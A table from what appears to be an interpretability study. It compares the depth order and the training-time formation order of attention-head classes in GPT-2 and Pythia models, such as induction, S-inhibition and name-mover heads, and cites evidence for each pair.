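The table sets the two orders side by side. Depth orders come from the circuits in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia 160M.

| Pair of classes | Depth order | Formation order | Evidence on formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token, induction | Previous-token first | Previous-token first in Pythia 1B, by attention pattern | Attention ratios at steps 512 and 1,000 (Xu; Xu). Removing the previous-token heads at step 512 did no harm. |
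| Duplicate-token, induction | Duplicate-token first in both GPT-2 models | Unknown | No timings for duplicate-token heads |
| Duplicate-token, S-inhibition | Duplicate-token first | Unknown for the heads, but signals for finding the repeated name come before suppression | Weight transplants by Dahiya and Blondin |
| Induction, S-inhibition | Induction first | Probably induction first | Induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens (Tigges and colleagues); S-inhibition still weak during the dip (*Detection Without Suppression*) |
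| Induction, name-mover | Induction first | Unclear | Soon after 2 billion tokens against 2 to 8 billion (Tigges and colleagues) |
| S-inhibition, name-mover | S-inhibition first | Probably name-mover first | Copying heads active and S-inhibition heads weak during the dip (Dahiya and Blondin; *Detection Without Suppression*) |
| Name-mover, copy-suppression | Name-mover first in GPT-2, no order in Pythia 160M | Name copying first in Pythia 160M | Copying heads active at step 2,000, when head 8.9 was almost inactive (Dahiya and Blondin) |
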